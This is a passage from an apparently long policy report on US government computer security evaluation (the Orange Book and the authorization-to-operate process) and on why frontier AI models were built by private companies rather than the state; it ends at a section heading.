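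A company began by sending in a proposal. The evaluators commented on the work but avoided giving advice, partly for legal reasons. They then studied the design in depth, tested the finished product and tried to break into it. Each rating applied to only one version, although companies with C2 and B1 products could later use a shorter procedure for updates.

The companies had helped draft the criteria and thought they knew what these meant, but several were surprised. IBM had expected its RACF security software to reach C2, but in 1984 it received only a C1. People said at the time that this was because RACF did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this check would slow the system too much, though a competing product included it and earned a C2.

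Evaluators also asked for much more paperwork than companies had expected. The Orange Book required little documentation for C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators reasonably wanted detailed design descriptions, because they could not judge a system they did not understand. In a 1988 online discussion, a contributor defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Commercial programmers often worked without design documents or let them go out of date, so companies hired people to write descriptions that their own developers did not use.

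### What the highest class cost

The best figures on cost come from LOCK, a government-funded project that set out to meet or exceed A1. Defence contracting rules required its developers to log their hours by task. Smith calculated that the formal specifications, proofs and related checks added 58 per cent to the cost of writing the security-critical software. All the high-assurance work, including extra checks on the encryption, added 26 per cent to the labour cost of the software project. One project is not enough to establish a general cost, and Smith points out that the records do not show whether the proofs saved or added work elsewhere.

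LOCK ran at about 97 per cent of the speed of the same manufacturer's ordinary system, although it added a second computer to make the security decisions. But it lacked features that users had come to expect. Its designers had followed the Orange Book's picture of a computer as a central machine with text terminals, so LOCK had no windows or graphics and gained networking only in 1992.

LOCK never received its A1 rating either. Secure Computing, which took over the project, had reviewed documents for every requirement, but the company was new and struggling, and the evaluators might have demanded expensive revisions. It instead gave the documents to its customers, who used them to support their own decisions on whether to approve the system.

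### Digital Equipment's secure VAX

The Orange Book's designers thought of B1 as "training wheels". They expected companies to start with a C2 rating, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then do the more ambitious work at B2 and above. By 1990, Lipner reports, only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. One was Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT and its partners had designed with security in mind. The other was SCOMP, which Honeywell developed with government money. Neither was a commercial success. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP, and the company that then owned Multics was about to discontinue it.

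Digital Equipment, one of the largest computer makers of the time, came close to adding a third. In 1981 it began planning a security kernel, a small core that checks every attempt to use data, for its VAX computers. The kernel ran underneath ordinary operating systems, so several could share one machine at different classification levels, each working as if it had the machine to itself. The company wanted an A1 rating.

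A 1982 study found the plan feasible, and a prototype was running by 1984. The developers then turned the prototype into a product of almost 50,000 program statements while specialists worked on the formal description of its design. Outside customers began full testing only in late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, although the formal description was still unfinished. Digital cancelled the product in 1990 because it did not expect to sell enough copies.

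The kernel was designed for time-sharing, but over those nine years many customers had moved to workstations, powerful computers for one person. The kernel also ran on a VAX model that was already slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest models. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in a building, and customers complained. Export controls would also have made it hard to sell an A1 system even to close NATO allies.

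Digital could have moved the kernel to newer hardware and added Ethernet, but that would have meant spending more on a product with few likely buyers. Steven Lipner, the manager who later wrote the history of the Orange Book, cancelled it, though some colleagues thought there were enough potential customers. Since Digital never put the kernel on sale, nobody can be sure who was right, but in 1990 Lipner had no example of a successful A1 product.

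### Why agencies did not buy what they had asked for

Walker's original plan depended on the government buying the products it had asked for, but it often didn't buy them. According to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, buyers tended to choose whatever was available, did the job and worked with their existing equipment, even at agencies whose rules called for rated products. Secure versions usually cost more and ran more slowly than the same company's standard system. Five of 30 government requests for bids from 1989 contained no security requirements. The sample is small, but ten of the 30 requests came from the Pentagon, which had the most secrets to protect.

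Evaluation was also slow. By 1990 the centre was completing about five evaluations a year, and an employee told the National Academies, "We don't speed things up." Many evaluators had little experience of complex systems, and ratings often arrived after a newer product had replaced the one evaluated.

The Military Airlift Command ended up with an unrated product. Sybase, a database company, spent about five years developing a database to B1 standards and released it in February 1990. The centre could not rate it because the criteria for databases were still in draft. The Air Force adopted it anyway, for the system the command used to control its flights around the world. The command was relying on Sybase's word that the database met the standard, twenty years after asking for a computer that could restrict secret information to some of its users.

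Mandatory access control was awkward as well. It worked reasonably well at the Pentagon's Air Force Data Service Center, where programmers with secret clearances wrote software for analysts with top secret data. But the Naval Research Laboratory tried it with military email and found it almost unusable. Someone reading a secret message may want to forward one unclassified paragraph from it, for example, and the rule on writing forbids this. Designers could exempt certain trusted programs from the rules, but then the security of the whole system depended on those programs.

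In 1987 the government lowered its security target. A new policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Companies could meet this standard with their normal products. The number of evaluations rose, reaching 17 in 1994, but no company started a new system for the higher B2 level or above.

### Locked settings and isolated networks

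Since few systems could safely hold secrets at several classification levels, agencies mostly ran commercial software on a separate network for each level and locked its settings. An administrator might remove unneeded programs, block removable drives, stop users from installing software and turn off services that accept connections from other machines. These steps close off ways to attack a computer, but they can break programs that rely on the disabled functions.

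Even an official rating could depend on such restrictions. In 1996 Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating only for computers that were not connected to a network and had their floppy disk drives disabled. The National Research Council had noted in 1991 that none of the computers the centre had rated included network software, and that adding it to some of them would cancel the rating. The computer would keep its security features, but nobody had checked the network software, which was the part most exposed to other machines.

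Isolating a network also cuts its programs off from the companies that made them. The best-known effect is the loss of automatic updates, which take a lot of work to replace, as the procedure for carrying Word updates into a classified building shows. The delay matters most for security fixes, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. An isolated computer is hard for them to reach, but someone inside the building can still plug in an infected drive, and malware on it can exploit the unpatched flaw.

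Support also becomes harder. When an ordinary company's computer develops a fault, the supplier's engineer can often connect to it remotely, check its settings and try a repair. An engineer cannot connect to a secret network from outside. The agency can describe the fault over the telephone, leaving out anything classified, or wait for someone with the right clearance to visit. It usually cannot send the computer's records to the supplier, because they may contain secret data.

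A less obvious difference is that software makers don't receive error reports from classified networks. When a program crashes on an ordinary computer, it can send its maker a report of what it was doing, sometimes with part of the computer's memory. The maker can then see which faults affect the most customers and fix those first. On a classified network, that memory might contain part of a secret document, so the report stays inside the network. The maker therefore knows least about how its product behaves on these networks, where locked settings are likely to cause faults that other customers never see.

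The National Research Council proposed a sensible reform that would replace most of the centre's long inspections with a design review, followed by systematic reports of security problems from customers. Products would reach the market sooner and improve with use. But users of classified networks could not easily send such reports, so the maker might never learn of problems that appeared only there.

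### Did hardened mean secure?

Even a mathematical proof covered only part of a system. In LOCK, the proofs and related checks found 68 per cent of the security flaws that the project detected in its most critical mechanisms, so they were worth doing. LOCK later became the Standard Mail Guard, a device that passes email between networks of different classification. Smith found that only 14 per cent of all the flaws detected during that work were of a kind that formal methods could catch. A proof can show that a design obeys its formal rules, but LOCK's rules covered secrecy and not speed or reliability, so the proofs could not reveal a design that would leave users without their email.

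Most products never had a proof. By the late 1990s, independent researchers had made a business of finding security holes in commercial software. Lipner writes that their work showed that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others".

By then the Orange Book was giving way to the Common Criteria, an international scheme that the participating countries adopted in 1999. The American centre had evaluated only American products, so other countries had set up their own schemes, and companies had to pay for two evaluations of the same product. The Common Criteria ended this duplication, but at first its evaluators asked for much the same documents as before. By 2005 some national bodies were questioning whether the process worked, and they eventually replaced the detailed examinations with narrower tests of specified security features. In 2014 the American body concluded that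 a broad evaluation of an operating system did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

This result is damaging for the usual kind of evaluation, but it reveals little about the highest classes. Only 15 of the 76 Orange Book evaluations were at B2 or above, and few customers used those products, so researchers had little reason to attack them. A C2 rating mainly showed that a system had certain features and that they appeared to work, and it was never meant to certify that the system could resist a skilled attacker.

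Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. Lipner argues that it led researchers and companies into dead ends, including mandatory access control, excessive documentation and features that customers never used, and that the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products. As of 2014, the only surviving high-security product was a descendant of SCOMP. The criticism is well informed, since Lipner had reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and tried to sell a product under it. It may also reflect a preference for another method, as Lipner went on to create Microsoft's programme for building security into software during development.

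The verdict on mandatory access control now looks too harsh. Lipner mentions SELinux, a version of it for Linux, as a product with few users. But since about the time Lipner was writing, Android has used SELinux to restrict what programs can do, and billions of people own Android phones. The phones enforce rules that an app cannot switch off, though they do not sort files into secret and top secret.

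The programme's supporters can also point to better security in ordinary products. In 1980 most commercial systems had no security features, according to the National Academies, but by 1990 a significant number let users control access to their files. Most big manufacturers sought a C2 rating for their standard operating systems, so banks and universities, as well as the Pentagon, got individual logins and security records. Many specialists credited government policy with the improvement.

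Companies might have added these features anyway. IBM and others were selling access controls for mainframes before the Orange Book, because businesses had begun to let many employees use the same computer. But most customers did not ask for much security, and a company that introduced a secure product could charge extra for only a year or two before buyers expected the same from everyone. The C2 requirement gave manufacturers a reason to add the features sooner, and probably to include them in products that would otherwise have lacked them.

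## How software was approved for use, and why that took so long

Even a product with a good Orange Book rating could not go straight into use. The evaluators had examined it on its own, and an official at each agency that wanted it still had to decide whether to accept the risk of running it on a particular network, with particular users and data. American agencies call this decision an authorization to operate, and they need one for every system, whether or not anybody has evaluated the products inside it.

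The second decision is needed because a leak would do far more harm on some networks than on others. A mapping program may be safe enough on a network where engineers plan road repairs but not on one that shows where submarines are. In *Outpaced*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, Carroll (2026) calls it a common misconception that one approval covers every later use. Another unit that wants the same software for a different mission, with different people and procedures, needs another authorization.

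*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) describes how the 42nd Communications Squadron, an Air Force unit, goes through both stages. Its staff first look for a requested program on the base's list of approved products, then on the Air Force's. If the program is on neither list, a local board decides whether to allow the request, and specialists elsewhere check the code for weaknesses. An authorizing official, the senior person who formally accepts the risk, makes the final decision. An approval lasts three years.

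### The Risk Management Framework

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, wrote the Risk Management Framework, the procedure that agencies follow. Most of the work concerns "controls", individual safeguards such as encrypting stored files or regularly reviewing who may log in. NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000 of them, and most military systems need several hundred.

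| Step | Who does most of the work | What they do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The agency's chief information officer and other senior officials | Set the agency's rules and assign responsibilities | Policies and document templates |
| Categorize | The system's owner, with the authorizing official | Judge the harm if information leaked, changed or became unavailable | A low, moderate or high rating for the system |
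| Select | The owner, with the authorizing official | Choose controls to suit the rating | A list of required controls |
| Implement | The owner's contractors | Install the controls and write procedures for users | A system security plan, with evidence such as scan results |
| Assess | Government or outside assessors | Read the documents, interview staff and test the controls | A security assessment report |
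| Authorize | The authorizing official | Weigh the remaining risk and decide | A signed memo with conditions and an expiry date |
| Monitor | The owner and the official's staff | Scan the system and assess any changes | Updated plans and reports |

Before any of these steps, a newcomer has to find the right official. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials for different kinds of work, and there is no central directory of them. Carroll gives the example of a system that monitors buildings on an air base, which might fall under the official for civil engineering, the one for base security, or both. Some programmes look for any official willing to take them on, a practice known as "authorizing official shopping".

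The rules are also open to interpretation. The Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5 both cover sensitive but unclassified information, but Level 5 applies to "national security systems" and costs more to meet. Commanders can sometimes decide whether a system qualifies, and they tend to think their own systems are critical. Even teams that only need somewhere to test software often choose Level 5, because moving up halfway through would be more disruptive than starting there.

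Officials also differ over which controls must be in place before they sign. Some require every applicable control, while others accept a small set of critical ones and allow the rest to be added later. They rarely publish their preferences, and some keep the necessary forms on internal websites that outsiders need special permission to open.

The assessment can be anything from a telephone call to a physical inspection. A good assessor needs to understand the software, the likely attackers and the mission, and few people know all three. Carroll reports that assessors have asked for documents about physical hardware even when the system ran in a rented cloud, where such documents made no sense. An assessor who doesn't understand a system can still complete the checklist, but the result gives little idea of the real risk.

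### Cloud services and secret data

An agency that runs software in a company's cloud has to consider the cloud's security as well as the software's. For unclassified services, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses a cloud once and shares the results with all agencies. Each agency still authorizes its own system, but it can rely on FedRAMP's work for the parts the cloud company runs. The Pentagon also gives clouds a provisional authorization for a particular Impact Level.

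Designing an application for a platform that officials have already approved can save a lot of work, because the platform may satisfy more than 80 per cent of the required controls. But a cloud company has often needed an agency to sponsor its first approval, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies wanted new services but would not pay for the extra staff.

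FedRAMP does not cover classified data. A system that holds secret data needs approval at a higher level. Raw intelligence usually belongs to a category called Sensitive Compartmented Information, which protects the sources and methods behind it. A military system that handles such data needs a second authorization from the intelligence agencies, under rules set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A few military officials can grant both authorizations.

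The intelligence agencies can approve software faster than the armed forces because their process is more uniform. However, their forms and required controls differ, so a company may have to prepare much of its evidence again. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the company builds the same services for its commercial, government, secret and top secret clouds, and that long approvals can delay more secure designs in some of them. Amazon has an interest in faster approval, but the complaint is plausible, since an agency can't benefit from a safer version until it is allowed to install it.

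### How long approval took

There is no reliable average for approval times. Carroll searched public and internal government records for typical times and found none, either for the whole process or for any one step. The available figures come from small or unexplained samples.

Porchia and Finkenstadt expect approval to take 6 to 18 months, and 24 in some cases. They based their account on earlier studies and 17 interviews with Navy and Air Force personnel in late 2024, so this is more an informed estimate than a measurement. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects at several federal agencies. The slowest project took 36 months, and more than half of the 20 lost time waiting for passwords or access to websites.

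A third estimate is that a first approval takes six months to three years, and that the delay can cost more than $1.5 million per system. It comes from a guide by a working group at the Advanced Technology Academic Research Center, which was promoting a faster method. FedTech (2025) quotes the guide without explaining how the group arrived at the numbers. Still, the cost is easy to believe if a company has to keep engineers on a project for a year or two before anyone may use it. Defense One (2025) reported that Liz Young McNally of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, called the process "a tremendous barrier" in both time and cost.

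People also measure approval time from different starting points. A programme manager may count from when the contract is signed, and an authorizing official from when a complete set of documents arrives. If the documents take a year to prepare and three months to review, the manager reports fifteen months and the official reports three.

Slow approval leaves an agency using old software, as an invented example shows. Suppose that approval takes *A* months, that the company improves its product continuously, and that the agency submits the newest version each time it approves the previous one. Each version is *A* months old when people start to use it and 2*A* months old when the next one replaces it, so the software in use is 1.5*A* months old on average. If approval takes 9 months, the software is 9 to 18 months old, and 13.5 on average.

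The agency could have newer software if it submitted a version every three months without waiting for the previous decision. Its software would then be 9 to 12 months old, or 10.5 on average, but the reviewers would have three versions to examine at once. The example also assumes that every new version needs a full approval, when in reality only "significant" changes do. Because nobody has defined that word precisely, a cautious manager may hold back a small fix for months while another installs it and risks an objection.

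### Why officials had little reason to hurry

For an authorizing official, asking for one more document before approving a system is nearly always the safe choice. The official formally accepts the risk and may have to explain the decision if attackers break in, but has traditionally not had to explain why useful software arrived a year late. The law emphasises preventing breaches, and the official answers to the chief information officer, not to the people waiting for the software. The programme, not the official, also pays for the controls.

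The workload makes this worse, because one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. A system with familiar-looking documents gets approved more easily than one with unfamiliar documents, even if the second is more secure. This favours established contractors over new companies.

The delay can do serious harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process". This is one person's belief about an unnamed case, so it does not show that faster approval would have saved those people. But it illustrates a risk that the usual incentives overlook, since an official can avoid blame for a breach by keeping a dangerous old version in service.

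Officials sometimes have good reason to delay signing. Once they have signed, they have little power to make a programme finish its security work, and the programme's manager would usually rather spend the money on features that users will notice. Companies also send in incomplete documents. In 2021 the GAO found that three of five weapons programmes it reviewed had signed contracts without specific cybersecurity requirements. Some contracts only required the company to "comply with the RMF" (the Risk Management Framework), and contractors complained that they could not tell what the government wanted.

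An agency could save a lot of time by accepting another agency's approval, an arrangement called reciprocity. The Pentagon encourages this, but an official who accepts a colleague's work is still responsible for the result. The official may not even know that the earlier approval exists, because the records are closed to outsiders and the original official has to grant access by hand. Even with access, the second official may want different controls or a different format. Many programme offices start again, uploading the same evidence to a new file. A product that the Air Force has approved may therefore have to repeat the process for the Army, and once more if it handles intelligence data.

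### Attempts to speed it up

The most important reform is continuous authorization, which Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, introduced in 2018. Officials ordinarily approve a finished version of a program, but under continuous authorization they approve how the team makes it, including the automatic tests that every change must pass. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) lists some of the methods a team must adopt, such as trying to break into its own software and keeping an inventory of components written by others. If the system that will receive the software also has continuous authorization, the team can install new releases almost immediately.

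The study's committee heard from Kessel Run and several Navy programmes, and judged that they had successfully copied commercial practice. These pioneers probably had better staff and more support than most programmes. Continuous authorization also does not shorten the first approval. Carroll argues that nearly all claims of an "ATO in a day" come from teams that already had the right tools and knew the right officials. A commercial company with an existing product may find it hard to qualify, because it would have to adapt its methods to the Pentagon's requirements.

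The Air Force's Fast Track approval, which relies more on realistic testing and less on paperwork, has taken as little as five weeks, Porchia and Finkenstadt report. Under the assumptions of the invented example, software in use would then be between 5 and 10 weeks old. But five weeks is a best case, and the method was designed for applications that run on an approved cloud.

In April 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, announced the Software Fast Track initiative, a similar-sounding plan for the whole department. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it would use AI tools to shorten approvals radically. Arrington also promised that she would be "blowing up the RMF". That September the department published a new scheme based on automation and constant monitoring, but in August 2026 Carroll thought it was too early to judge the results. Without records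 of how long approvals took before, it will be hard to show how much time any of these changes has saved.

Congress targeted the incentives directly in the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026, which set deadlines for authorizations and required officials to explain delays in writing. The law also lets programmes appeal when an approval stalls and requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on its decisions. Carroll considers this the only reform that holds officials accountable for being slow. The law does not bind the intelligence agencies, so a system that also needs their approval can still be delayed there.

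Other reforms aim to replace hand-written evidence. The National Academies recommended that continuous authorization rely mainly on evidence that software generates and updates with each delivery, backed by independent teams who try to break in. Carroll wants every agency to use the same machine-readable format, so that companies don't have to rewrite the same facts for each official. In October 2026 the Army was preparing to go further with Project Gatekeeper, in which AI will examine companies' code in an isolated environment, according to *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026).

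Faster programming has made slow approval a more pressing problem. *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI* (Lavelle, 2025) describes a Navy aviator's request for a tool to plan flights against submarines. Lavelle, a Navy engineer, received the request at 9:04 one morning and by 12:40 had sent back a working program of more than 5,000 lines, all written by AI. If such a program then needs nine months of approval, the approval accounts for almost all of the wait. The Pentagon issued procedures for AI-assisted software development that took effect in September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

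### The case for caution

Even critics of the approval process accept that somebody has to check the software. Hunt (2025), in *The Pentagon's software approval process is broken*, calls the process's principles sound. The National Academies give the example of a well-written program that is unsafe because an administrator protects it with the password "Password123". A review of the whole system can catch this, but an evaluation of the product alone would not. Reviewers can also find missing encryption, or former employees who can still log in.

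In 2018 the GAO reported that testers posing as an enemy had taken control of weapon systems "relatively easily" and mostly without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to test systems with simulated attacks before an enemy attacks them, but a weaker reason to require several hundred pages of documents.

Some delay can protect an agency. In early 2024 an attacker hid a back door in xz Utils, a free compression tool included in many Linux systems, and an engineer discovered it about five weeks after the first affected release. An agency that installed every release at once might have let the attacker in, while one running nine months behind would never have installed the bad versions. But delay is dangerous when the flaw is already in the version people are using. In 2021 such a flaw was found in Log4j, another widely used free component, and its users had to update as fast as they could.

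In January 2025, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advised the Pentagon, proposed a much bolder reform in which companies would skip approval before use but be fined if something went wrong. This would suit low-risk information better than secrets such as a list of undercover agents, because a fine cannot make leaked information secret again. Carroll rejects the idea for that reason, and would instead require software to meet a short, published list of critical controls before use, followed by constant testing. Nuclear command systems and some other high-risk equipment would stay under the stricter rules.

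A hurried review is most likely to miss flaws that take time to understand. Lavelle found that the flight planner's AI-written code needed thirty tests, when five would have been enough for code written by hand, and thought that the models of mid-2025 probably introduced more security flaws than an average programmer. Models have improved greatly since then, and can find flaws as well as create them. But the traditional process was never good at judging code either, because it concentrates on whether a system has the required controls and whether people use them properly. The National Academies warn that reviewers cannot make badly written software secure afterwards.

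Automation would also create a new target. To reuse one agency's findings at another, AI would need access to records of weaknesses in systems across the government, and anyone who broke into those records would know where to attack. Carroll therefore wants to try the idea on unimportant, unclassified systems first.

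## Why frontier AI arose in private firms

Companies decide which frontier models to build, pay for them and put them on sale before an agency starts to approve them. Ben Buchanan, who was President Biden's special adviser on AI, thinks this breaks with about a century of history. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a podcast interview with Klein (2025), he called AI "the first revolutionary technology that is not funded by the Department of Defense", then added "basically". He listed earlier technologies that had relied on the department's money: nuclear weapons, spaceflight, radar, GPS, large-scale aviation, the early internet and the early microprocessor.

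Buchanan has also put the claim in other ways. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said AI was "probably the first one since the railroad" to come almost entirely from the private sector. In Practical AI's *AI policy and the battle for computing power* (2026), he gave the period as the last hundred years or so. His claim is mainly about funding, because he accepts that companies often invented things the government paid for. With nuclear weapons and space, he told ChinaTalk, private firms may have done the work, but "the government's cutting the check".

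In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) write that AI has roots in government-funded science, but that "scaling up AI has been essentially a private-sector activity". Both worked in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises companies including Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer of the industry.

The argument holds only if the state led the development of the earlier technologies, did not lead the development of AI, and had less knowledge of AI and less control over it as a result.

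### Did the state lead earlier technologies?

Nuclear weapons and GPS fit the claim well, since no private customer would have paid to develop either. Chips fit it less clearly. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, told a House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Too Critical to Fail* (2024), that Silicon Valley would never have developed if the government had not bought so many semiconductors for the moon programme. This is plausible, given how many early chips went into Apollo and Minuteman. But an industry's first big customer has not necessarily paid for its inventions. Bell Labs, which belonged to the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor in 1947. Intel designed its first microprocessor, released in 1971, for a Japanese calculator company, though the microprocessor is on Buchanan's list.

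Companies also developed television and the mobile phone, mostly for paying customers. Neither is on the list of technologies that the armed forces badly wanted. A book review in The Spectator groups satellite internet and advanced semiconductors with AI as products of private companies rather than government labs. Satellite internet is a weak counterexample because SpaceX, its main provider, relied on government launch contracts as it grew. Advanced chips are a better one because commercial buyers have paid for most of the progress since the government became a minor customer.

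The railway is also an odd comparison for an industry that grew up without state help. American railways were private companies, but the federal government gave them more than 100 million acres of public land and lent money to the builders of the first transcontinental line. The writer Derek Thompson, citing the historian Richard White, credits railways with creating the modern lobbying industry and changing the government's relationship with business. They are therefore a good precedent for an industry that the state helped and then struggled to govern.

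"First in a century" is therefore too strong, but the state did usually pay for the early development of the technologies that mattered most in war, and so understood them before most other people did.

### The public money behind AI

AI research also relied on military money for decades. The US Navy helped pay for the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958. It was an early neural network, a program that learns by adjusting numerical weights, as today's models do. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, began to support AI laboratories at several universities. In 1983 the agency started a ten-year programme called Strategic Computing, which cost about $1 billion.

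Buchanan told Practical AI that the government was "footing the bill for everything" from the 1960s to the 1980s but had largely stopped funding AI on a big scale by the 1990s. In his account, little happened until about 2012, when machine learning took off and companies such as Google drove it forward.

The Pentagon never left the field of AI, even though frontier models came from private firms. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, grew out of a DARPA project that began in 2003. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, an official at the agency estimated that about 70 per cent of its programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy. That estimate counts every programme with some AI in it, whatever its budget, so it doesn't mean that DARPA is building anything like a frontier model.

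The breakthrough of 2012 came from a public university. Three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet. Canadian public grants had supported the senior member of the team, Geoffrey Hinton, for years. The researchers trained AlexNet on labelled pictures that other academics had compiled, using two graphics cards that Nvidia sold to gamers. Google bought the team's company the next year. In 2017 Google's own researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

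Susannah Glickman, a historian at Stony Brook University, makes a broader objection in *The Defense Tech Paradox, with Susannah Glickman* (Manes, Glickman and Patja, 2025). She argues that the United States has long used military spending as its industrial policy, meaning deliberate support for particular industries. From the Reagan years onward, she says, this support became less visible and went to small defence contractors and manufacturing schemes. Some firms lobbied for industrial policy while insisting they had nothing to do with it. Palantir, one of her examples, started with help from a venture capital fund that the CIA had set up.

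Freedman (2026), in *AI, Automation, and War*, reviews a book that traces the digital revolution from its origins in military contracts to the armed forces' reliance on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls the US government the "chief enabler" of American AI firms under both Biden and Trump, through investment, executive orders and a reluctance to regulate.

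These critics are right that the technology industry owes a great deal to the state. But Palantir is not typical, because it builds products around other companies' frontier models. Favourable policy is also different from a contract, and no defence ministry ordered GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, or paid for its training.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating who funded the ideas, who built the technology and who controls it as one question. For the atomic bomb, the US government paid for most of the research, hired companies such as DuPont and General Electric to help build it, and kept the finished weapons. For frontier AI, governments, universities and companies all paid for the ideas. Companies then paid for and built the models, and those companies decide, within the law, who may use them and on what terms. Glickman's history mostly concerns the ideas and the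 origins of the industry, while Buchanan's claim is strongest on construction.

### Why companies did the building

In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published a paper on what they called scaling laws. They found that language models' errors in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size increased. A company could therefore estimate how much a larger training run would improve its model before paying for the run. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that GPT-3, which followed a few months later, was further evidence that big investments in AI would pay off.

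The investments soon became very large. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training a leading model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year, a rate that makes it about 80 times as high after five years. Hardware accounts for much of the increase, but training runs have also become longer, and researchers' pay makes up a growing share of the total.

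The government stayed out partly because it lacked a reason to spend so much on an unproven idea. Cost alone does not explain its absence, since the Air Force's SAGE network of the 1950s and 1960s cost more, even without adjusting for inflation, than any AI supercomputer had by early 2025. Buchanan recalls that when he joined the White House in 2021, he believed computing power was central to AI but could not prove it to anyone. By the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, companies had both the evidence and a product.

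Companies could take the risk because they hoped to sell the result to almost everyone. Buchanan and Collins point out that nuclear weapons and spaceflight had no immediate commercial use. AI firms, by contrast, found customers quickly, and investors supplied sums that once only governments could raise. Better models brought in more users and more investment, which paid for the next model. Pilz and colleagues report that in 2025 Microsoft announced plans to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure, and Amazon's cloud business more than $100 billion.

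The companies also had a head start with equipment. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 68 per cent of the world's cloud market in 2019, so they already knew how to build and run large data centres. They could use the same machines to train a model and then to answer customers' questions with it. A government laboratory without customers would have had to justify the whole cost as research.

Staffing was another obstacle for the state. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study which found that 70 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States between 2010 and 2021 came from abroad. A company can employ such people on work visas, but an American security clearance generally requires citizenship, so a secret government project would have had to do without many of them. Richard Murray, a Caltech professor who helped lead a 2019 study of military software, told the House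 hearing that the Pentagon often put the skilled developers it did have in jobs where they could not use their skills. His study recommended a separate career track for them, but five years later the Pentagon apparently still had not created one.

### How far the balance has shifted

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies. The count comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff choose which models are notable. Many of the 95 are not frontier models. Companies' share of frontier models alone is probably even higher, because those cost the most to train.

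The pattern also holds in China, where Alibaba released 11 of the notable models, behind only OpenAI with 19 and Google with 12. Companies build the leading models there even though the government is much more involved in the technology industry than the US government is. This suggests that the economics of AI matter more than America's hands-off policy.

Computing power has moved in the same direction. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, which they define as machines that have chips suited to training AI and at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Their figures for the leading machine are as follows.

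| Date | Most powerful AI supercomputer | Owner | AI chips | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 28,000 | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese government | 108,000 | Unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 38,000 | $600 million |
| June 2023 | Frontier | US government | 38,000 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | $900 million |
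| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | $7 billion |

Governments still owned the leading supercomputer in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out, so lack of a big enough computer was not why the state missed frontier AI. Scientists in many fields had to share government supercomputers such as Frontier and Summit, while a company could use a whole machine for one model for months. The data used to identify the leading supercomputer may omit some large private machines, since they cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing and companies publish less about their systems than governments do.

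Companies' share of the computing power in the data rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent, with mixed ownership making up the rest. The real shift may be larger, because the data probably miss more private machines than public ones.

In March 2025 the largest known public-sector supercomputer was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. It had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus, built by xAI, the maker of Grok, but cost $600 million, less than a tenth as much. The government seems to have bought well, even allowing for the discounts that public buyers often get and the fact that Colossus's price is an estimate, but it spent far less than xAI. El Capitan can do roughly the AI work of 44,000 H100s, a widely used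 Nvidia chip. Stanford HAI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, so El Capitan's share was about a quarter of 1 per cent.

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that a newer public machine has since overtaken El Capitan on the best-known ranking of supercomputers. LineShine belongs to China's national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen. But this result is a poor guide to who leads in AI computing. The ranking tests high-precision calculations, which AI rarely needs, and IT-Online reports that LineShine relies entirely on general-purpose processors. Companies also have little reason to enter, because the test takes a valuable machine away from paying work.

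The US government launched its own AI project, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. It is meant to combine the computers and scientific data of 17 national laboratories, not to build a government rival to ChatGPT. The executive order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but The Hamiltonian Journal points out that it is a platform for scientific research and has no mechanism for bringing in what companies have learned about scaling.

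### What the state can know and control

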